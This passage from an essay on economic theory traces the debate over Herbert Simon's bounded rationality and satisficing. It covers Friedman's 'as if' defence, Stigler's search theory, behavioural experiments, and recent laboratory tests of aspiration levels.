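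His other objections apply more widely. Simon pointed out that unbiased forecasts can be part of all sorts of decision rules, including irrational ones. Besides forecasting, people deal with uncertainty by gathering better data, buying insurance, holding inventory, making their products less like their competitors' and looking for safer options. A firm with only a few rivals also has to guess what they will do, knowing that they are guessing too. Simon complained that rational expectations models leave this problem out instead of solving it.

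The theory is also unclear about how people come to hold rational expectations. In his Nobel lecture, Simon cited work by Albert Ando and Benjamin Friedman showing that its policy conclusions can change when conditions keep shifting and people are still learning. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, likewise found the literature "strangely vague" about how anyone could reach the required forecasts. He noted that whether competition drives out poor forecasters depends on how costly and difficult good forecasting is. Simon thought in 1978 that it was too early to judge the theory. Economists have since adopted it widely, and even the critical essay *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations* says that most of today's economic models rely on it.

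### Friedman's defense of unrealistic assumptions

Many economists had a general reason for not worrying about how people decide. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that we should test a theory by comparing its predictions with experience, and that testing its assumptions separately is a mistake. His example was the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but it fails badly for a feather. He argued that nobody can tell from the air pressure alone whether the formula will be accurate enough.

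Friedman applied the same reasoning to people. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the complicated formulas for the paths of the balls, so one can predict his shots by assuming he knows them, even though he doesn't. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they calculated how to get the highest expected returns. Whatever actually guides a firm's decisions, even habit or chance, the firm will prosper if its behavior happens to come close to maximizing returns and will lose resources if it doesn't.

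Friedman's case is strongest when he asks critics which unrealistic assumptions matter. Every theory leaves things out. Nobody objects when an economist studying the wheat market ignores the color of the traders' eyes, so critics who object when an economist ignores how businessmen set prices have to show that including this would improve the predictions. Friedman thought they had rarely tried. They had mostly asked businessmen how they made decisions, which he compared to asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long.

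### Simon's reply

Simon used much of his Nobel lecture to answer this position. He first addressed the claim that economists can test the assumption of maximizing only through its large-scale consequences. "But we do have microscopes," he said. Researchers can watch people decide, second by second if necessary, and theories of maximizing and of bounded rationality make different predictions about what they will see. Friedman could answer that economists want to explain markets, not thought processes. Simon replied that how firms decide is worth explaining in its own right.

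Simon also used Friedman's physics example against him. The falling-body formula works when air resistance is small, and the assumption of a vacuum is therefore nearly true. Nobody would use it for a heavy object sinking in molasses. Friedman had conceded that a fuller theory, covering air resistance, can help to predict where the simple formula will fail. Simon argued that economists need a theory of decision-making for the same reason. This methodological argument seems right to me only if the fuller theory predicts the failures, which Simon still had to show.

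The argument from survival is weaker than it looks, because a firm needs a profit to survive, but not the highest possible profit. In his other 1978 lecture, Simon made two further points about evolutionary arguments in general. A system that improves by small steps can settle at a point where every small change makes things worse, though a large one would make them better. And if conditions keep changing, it may never settle. Strong competition would narrow the gap between the profit a firm needs to survive and the highest possible profit, so the strength of this reply depends on how competitive the industry is.

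Simon then asked whether the large-scale facts are evidence for maximizing at all. The best-known fact is that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Simon cited Gary Becker, a leading advocate of the economic approach to behavior, who showed in a 1962 paper that demand would slope downward even if people did not maximize. Peck (2004) explains that Becker considered shoppers who try to keep buying what they bought before, and shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford.

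The random shoppers are easy to work out. Suppose each has 100 dollars for apples and bread, and the share that goes on apples is equally likely to be anything from nothing to everything. On average they spend half their money on apples. By the formula in Peck (2006), average purchases are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{I}{2p},$$

where $I$ is income and $p$ is the price of apples. At 2 dollars each they buy 25 apples on average, and at 4 dollars they buy 12.5. Nobody has compared the value of apples and bread. The higher price simply puts many of the old purchases out of reach.

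Peck also shows that a utility maximizer who always spends half of income on apples would buy exactly these average amounts. Friedman can therefore say that the crowd behaves as if it maximized, which is all he needs to predict its purchases, and Simon can say that the purchases are no evidence that anyone maximizes. They are no evidence of satisficing either, since choosing at random produces them too. Becker's result is also limited in what it explains. According to the economics website Econlib, Israel Kirzner replied in 1962 that a market could not reach equilibrium if everyone took prices as given, so at least some people must act with a purpose. That purpose could still be to find a price that is good enough.

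Executive pay was a more ambitious case, because Simon claimed that his own kind of theory explained it better. Average pay at the top of a company rises with the logarithm of the company's size. Simon had explained this in 1957 by supposing that custom fixes the ratio between a manager's salary and the salaries of the people directly below. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and earns 50 percent more than they do. A company with 1,000 workers earning $40,000 each has 100 supervisors earning $60,000, ten managers earning $90,000 and a president earning $135,000. A company with 10,000 workers needs one more level, so its president earns $202,500. Each tenfold increase in size raises the president's pay by 50 percent. Strictly, this means that the logarithm of pay, rather than pay itself, rises in step with the logarithm of size.

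Lucas had derived the same pattern from profit maximization, but according to Simon, he needed very particular assumptions about how managerial ability is distributed. Simon's explanation is simpler, but it does not explain the size of the ratio, which is the most interesting number, since custom could as easily have set it at 20 percent or 100 percent. A defender of maximizing might say that competition for managers sets the ratio.

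The most direct challenge to Friedman's "as if" claim came from choices that did not fit it. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues studied people who owned property in low-lying areas and could buy flood insurance. Whether they bought it depended more on their own experience of floods than on the facts about the risk, or even their own beliefs about it. Simon stressed that this evidence concerns what people did and not just how they thought. It counts heavily against subjective expected utility as a description of households. It is weaker evidence about firms, since a homeowner who misjudges flood risk does not face competitors who insure more wisely.

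Friedman had also asked for a rival theory that predicts better, and Simon accepted that critics need one, quoting the political saying "you can't beat something with nothing." He thought economists now had an "embarrassing richness of alternatives," though he granted these did not yet form a coherent theory. In the meantime, he advised economists to rework their analyses with different assumptions about how people decide, and to be wary of any conclusion that changed. The conclusion that demand slopes downward does not change, since it holds even for Becker's shoppers, who choose at random.

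## How economists received the theory, 1961 to the present

Economists could easily agree with Simon that people have to search for their options, but many concluded that his satisficer is simply an optimizer who counts the cost of searching. Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) gave this idea its most influential form. A shopper looking for a used car should keep asking sellers for prices until one more inquiry is expected to save less than it costs, so people will search more when they are spending more and when prices vary more between sellers. Stigler later recalled that economists accepted the idea quickly and with almost no controversy. If his account of search is right, a "good enough" choice is just the best a person can do when search is costly, and economists don't need a new theory of choice.

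### The best price for a house

In the appendix to his 1955 paper, six years before Stigler, Simon had calculated an optimum of this kind for the house seller. (In his Nobel lecture, he mistakenly placed the calculation in the 1956 paper.) The seller sets an acceptance price for each day. Simon showed that today's best acceptance price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and setting the best prices from then on, so the seller has to work backward from the last day.

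Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars. On day three the seller must take whatever comes, which is 15,000 dollars on average. On day two, then, the seller should accept anything above 15,000. Half of all offers are that high, and they average 17,500, so a seller who still has the house on day two can expect

$$0.5 \times 17{,}500 + 0.5 \times 15{,}000 = 16{,}250.$$

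This is the acceptance price for day one. An offer exceeds it with probability 0.375, and such offers average 18,125, so the whole plan is worth

$$0.375 \times 18{,}125 + 0.625 \times 16{,}250 \approx 16{,}953.$$

Simon again objected that real sellers don't know these odds. He thought they start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust it. In his Nobel lecture, he complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization." Stigler's theory required people who could not calculate the best choice to also work out how much calculation was worthwhile.

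But a satisficer also needs a way to set an aspiration level. The table compares several ways of selling the house, in the market just described and in a poorer one. The seller always accepts whatever offer comes on day three.

| How the seller decides | Average price, offers from 10,000 to 20,000 | Average price, offers from 8,000 to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best acceptance prices for that market | 16,953 | 12,172 |
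| Aspiration level of 15,000 | 16,875 | 11,000 |
| Aspiration level of 19,000 | 15,855 | 11,000 |
| Refuse the first offer, then take the second only if it is higher | 15,833 | 11,500 |
| Take the first offer | 15,000 | 11,000 |

In the first market, a fixed aspiration level of 15,000 dollars leaves the seller only 78 dollars short of the optimum, while a level of 19,000 leaves the seller about 1,100 short. Doing well therefore depends on guessing the right level, and 15,000 happens to be the average offer. In the poorer market, the same level is useless because no offer reaches it. Simon's objection to the optimizer applies to this satisficer too, though one number is easier to guess than a range of probabilities.

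A seller who knows nothing about the market can still learn from the offers. In both markets, using the first offer as the aspiration level for day two does better than accepting it. The result is still well short of the optimum, but three days leave little time to learn. This supports Simon's picture of a seller who adjusts, but also shows that adjusting does not fully make up for not knowing the market.

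Simon conceded that in the long run, adjustable aspiration levels might lead to the same choices as optimal search. If so, an economist studying a settled market could use Stigler's model of optimal search as a shortcut, but the two theories predict different choices when people face something new.

Stigler's version also suited economists' habits better. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) suggests that Simon's approach initially attracted little attention because it offered neither optimization nor a set of axioms. Later economists borrowed the term "bounded rationality" for their own projects. *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (Sent, 2005) discusses Thomas Sargent, a leading rational expectations economist, and the game theorist Robert Aumann, and argues that such work misrepresents Simon by using bounded rationality to strengthen the mainstream theory he opposed. In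 game theory, for example, theorists can assume limited rationality to derive solutions they want but cannot get from fully rational players.

### Measuring departures from the standard theory

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of accounts of effective behavior. For many psychologists and economists, it means the study of systematic errors. This work owes most to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In his Nobel lecture, Simon praised their experiments as some of the most convincing refutations of subjective expected utility.

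In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) describes one of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiments. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and officials can choose between two programs. One will save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain program. Another group read about the same two programs, described by how many people would die. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

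In 1995 the economist Colin Camerer described the goal of such research as "to test whether normative rules are systematically violated" and to find theories that explain the violations. Another economist, John Conlisk, wrote that biases are "not fragile effects which easily disappear." *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) quotes both passages and criticizes this approach.

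Behavioral economists have often dealt with such findings by changing the utility function. David Laibson's 1997 model, for example, gives extra weight to immediate rewards, but its consumer still maximizes utility. Giarlotta and Petralia contrast this with Simon's 1955 model, in which people apply simple rules instead of maximizing. An economist can therefore accept all of these experimental results without adopting satisficing.

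Some of the experiments do point to a procedure, however. Tversky and Kahneman offered people two lotteries:

- The first gives a 6 percent chance of winning 45 dollars, a 1 percent chance of winning 30 and a 3 percent chance of losing 15.
- The second gives a 7 percent chance of winning 45 dollars, a 1 percent chance of losing 10 and a 2 percent chance of losing 15.

About 58 percent chose the first lottery, although its expected value is lower, at 2.55 dollars against 2.75. When the experimenters split up the prizes so that people could see the second lottery was never worse, everyone chose the second. Rubinstein explains that many people treat 6 and 7 percent as roughly equal, and 2 and 3 percent as well. They cancel those parts and compare what is left, a gain of 30 dollars and a loss of 10. This shrinks the problem to a manageable size, as Simon thought people do.

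By the end of his life, Simon believed that the evidence had settled the debate in his favor. He wrote in *Bounded Rationality in Social Science* (2000) that maximizing expected utility was "rapidly disappearing" as the core of the theory of rationality. This was premature for economics, since much of behavioral economics still assumed that people maximize and had changed only what they maximize.

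### Simple rules in suitable surroundings

The psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer think that both Stigler's followers and the researchers who study bias miss Simon's point. They object that optimizing under constraints can demand even more knowledge than ordinary optimizing, and that research on biases judges people by the very theories Simon rejected. They start instead from Simon's 1990 image of rational behavior as shaped by a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's ability to compute as the other. They use the term ecological rationality to mean "making good (enough) decisions by exploiting the structure of the environment."

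They admit that Simon sometimes encouraged the study of errors. In 1947 he wrote of the irrational elements that bound the area of rationality.

In one of their examples, the task is to decide which of two German cities is larger. Someone who recognizes only one of the names can pick that one. Given recognition rates from a survey of American students, this heuristic alone was right in about 65 percent of all pairs. Adding nine facts about each recognized city and combining them statistically raised the figure by only about 7 percentage points. The heuristic works because people hear more about large cities, so it would be little help in deciding which city is farther above sea level.

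The same approach gives the house seller a better way to set an aspiration level, if there are enough offers. The seller looks at a certain number of offers without accepting any, then takes the next one that beats them all. Letting the first 37 percent go by gives the best chance of getting the single best offer, but that chance is only 37 percent, and the seller has to look at 74 percent of the offers on average. A seller who would be content with any offer in the top tenth can let just a dozen go by and have a better than 80 percent chance of success, whether there are 100 offers or 1,000.

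People seem to search in roughly this way. Seale and Rapoport (1997) had 25 people search through sequences of 80 values. A rule of this type described 21 of them at least as well as either of two rival rules, though it matched only 41 to 74 percent of their decisions. The rule fails badly when the options get worse over time, as when the most attractive partners pair off first, because no later option will beat the early ones.

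This failure shows a weakness in the approach. A simple rule works only as well as it fits the environment, and Todd and Gigerenzer do not settle how people choose the right rule. The disease experiment is also awkward for them, since both groups faced the same programs with the same consequences. But they have a good reply to some other evidence. People often seem overconfident in their answers to general-knowledge questions. Gigerenzer and two colleagues found in 1991 that this overconfidence disappeared when they drew the questions at random instead of selecting them, and a later review of more than a hundred studies supported their finding.

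### Rubinstein's exchange with Simon

The economic theorist Ariel Rubinstein wrote the procedure of choice directly into mathematical models. In one model, a person facing a long list looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. Suppose this person likes *b* best, then *a*, then *c*. From the list *a, b, c* they take *a*, but from the list *a, b* they take *b*. Someone who always took the highest-ranked item on the list could not make both choices, whatever their ranking. Stigler had asked where an aspiration level comes from. Rubinstein thought a theorist could treat it as a given trait of the person, as economists already treat tastes.

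Rubinstein sent Simon a draft of his book and printed Simon's objections in the last chapter. Simon wrote in December 1996 that economists at that point needed evidence about which models were worth building, not more models. "Facts do not come from the armchair," he told Rubinstein. He also complained that Rubinstein had ignored decades of psychology, including computer programs that simulated in detail how people solve problems.

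Rubinstein replied that economic models, like models in logic, can clarify how ideas are connected and do not have to predict behavior. His example was Harold Hotelling's model of vendors on a main street, in which each vendor moves toward the center to gain a larger share of the customers. Real vendors have other motives and may set up elsewhere, but the model isolates the effect of this one. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, takes the same approach in four models built around people's reasoning procedures.

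Rubinstein's answer does not meet Simon's demand, because the two men wanted different things from a theory. If a model need not fit behavior, its success gives no reason to think that anyone uses the procedure it describes. Rubinstein himself had the impression that attempts to model bounded rationality had "yet to find the right track." His book also shows, without using data, why one obvious way of testing for satisficing cannot work.

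### Why final choices are not enough

Suppose a person always searches in the same order and always applies the same aspiration level. If nothing is satisfactory, they take the last option they looked at. Now rank all the options by these rules:

1. Every satisfactory option ranks above every unsatisfactory one.
2. Among satisfactory options, those earlier in the search order rank higher.
3. Among unsatisfactory options, those later in the search order rank higher.

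A satisficer takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. One ranking puts this option at the top of every set, so the satisficer makes the same choices as someone who maximizes according to that ranking, and nobody can tell them apart from their choices alone.

For example, a diner walks past four cafés, A, B, C and D, in that order, and finds only B and D good enough. The ranking implied by the diner's choices is B, D, C, A. An observer who sees where the diner eats when various cafés are closed will conclude that B is the favorite, even though the diner might enjoy D far more and reaches it only when B is closed.

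The theory still rules out some behavior, as long as the person examines the options in a fixed order. Three options form three pairs and one set of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. Only six fit a satisficer with a fixed order, and the same six fit a maximizer. With four options, 24 patterns out of 20,736 fit. If the order can change freely, satisficing fits every pattern, because one can always say that every option was satisfactory and that the person happened to see the chosen one first.

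### Recording the search

Experimenters therefore need to see what people do before they make a final choice. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, worked out what experimenters can learn from the provisional choices people make while thinking. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, then recorded such choices in an experiment with students at New York University.

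Each option was an amount of money, written out in words as an arithmetic problem. Students chose among 10, 20 or 40 options, each with either three or seven additions and subtractions. They had two minutes and could change their selection at any time. Their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so they had an incentive to always keep selected the best option they had found so far. The experiment covered 76 students and 1,066 rounds.

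Two findings favor Simon. The students mostly moved from lower amounts to higher ones, as people do if they work out one option at a time and keep the best. They also tended to stop once they had found an amount above a certain level. Caplin and colleagues estimated this aspiration level for each version of the task, using the 68 students who moved upward most reliably:

| Number of options | Aspiration level, easy problems (dollars) | Decisions that fit | Aspiration level, hard problems (dollars) | Decisions that fit |
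|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 90% | 6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 11.18 | 87% | 9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 15.54 | 82% | 10.84 | 78% |

Someone who stopped or continued at random would fit 50 percent of the time. The comparison is somewhat generous, since the researchers estimated the levels from the same decisions. But they also tested the idea that students searched for a fixed time, and it failed because students who found a large amount early stopped early.

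These results also allow a test of Stigler's view. An optimal searcher stops when the expected gain from one more option no longer covers the cost of examining it. This cost should be higher for hard problems, so the aspiration level should be lower, as it was. But the level should not depend on the number of options. Another 22 students did the task without a time limit, and only their final selection counted. Their estimated aspiration level for easy problems was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. The students had seen the odds of each amount. Given those odds, these levels would be optimal for someone who cares only about expected winnings if examining one more option cost about 32 cents with 10 options and 6 cents with 40. But the problems were equally hard, so this cost should have been the same. The pattern looks more like Simon's principle that people aim higher when good options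 are plentiful.

The optimal searcher should also become less demanding as the two minutes run out, because a late discovery is less likely to affect the payment. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students did this. They suggested that the students were using a rule of thumb that works well enough in many situations, instead of adjusting it to each one.

Other experiments give more mixed results. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose among products. They found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and that their rule for stopping the search combined features of optimal search and satisficing. *A Satisficing Choice Model* uses records of search and choice to model consumers, because a satisficer's choice depends on the order in which they look at the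 options.

Web browsing offers similar records outside the laboratory. In the lecture *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) pointed out that a satisficer should buy the last item they looked at, unless they looked at everything. A shopper who views six books and goes back to buy the second would break this rule. Simon's own theory could still explain the purchase, however, because the shopper's aspiration level may have fallen during the search.

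A large online experiment by Victor Aguiar and colleagues in 2023 provided evidence for a different part of the theory. According to Giarlotta and Petralia, the results counted against a standard model in which people maximize preferences that vary at random, but not against models in which people notice only some of their options. This supports Simon's distinction between the available set $A$ and the considered set $A_c$, but does not show how people choose within the considered set.

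Theorists have meanwhile studied how satisficing would affect markets. In a 2021 model by Christopher Tyson, shoppers satisfice because they do not fully perceive their own preferences. When two firms set prices at the same time, they can charge a higher markup over cost if shoppers perceive their preferences less clearly. Friedman had asked critics of maximizing for better predictions about markets, and Tyson's model makes a prediction about prices that economists could test.
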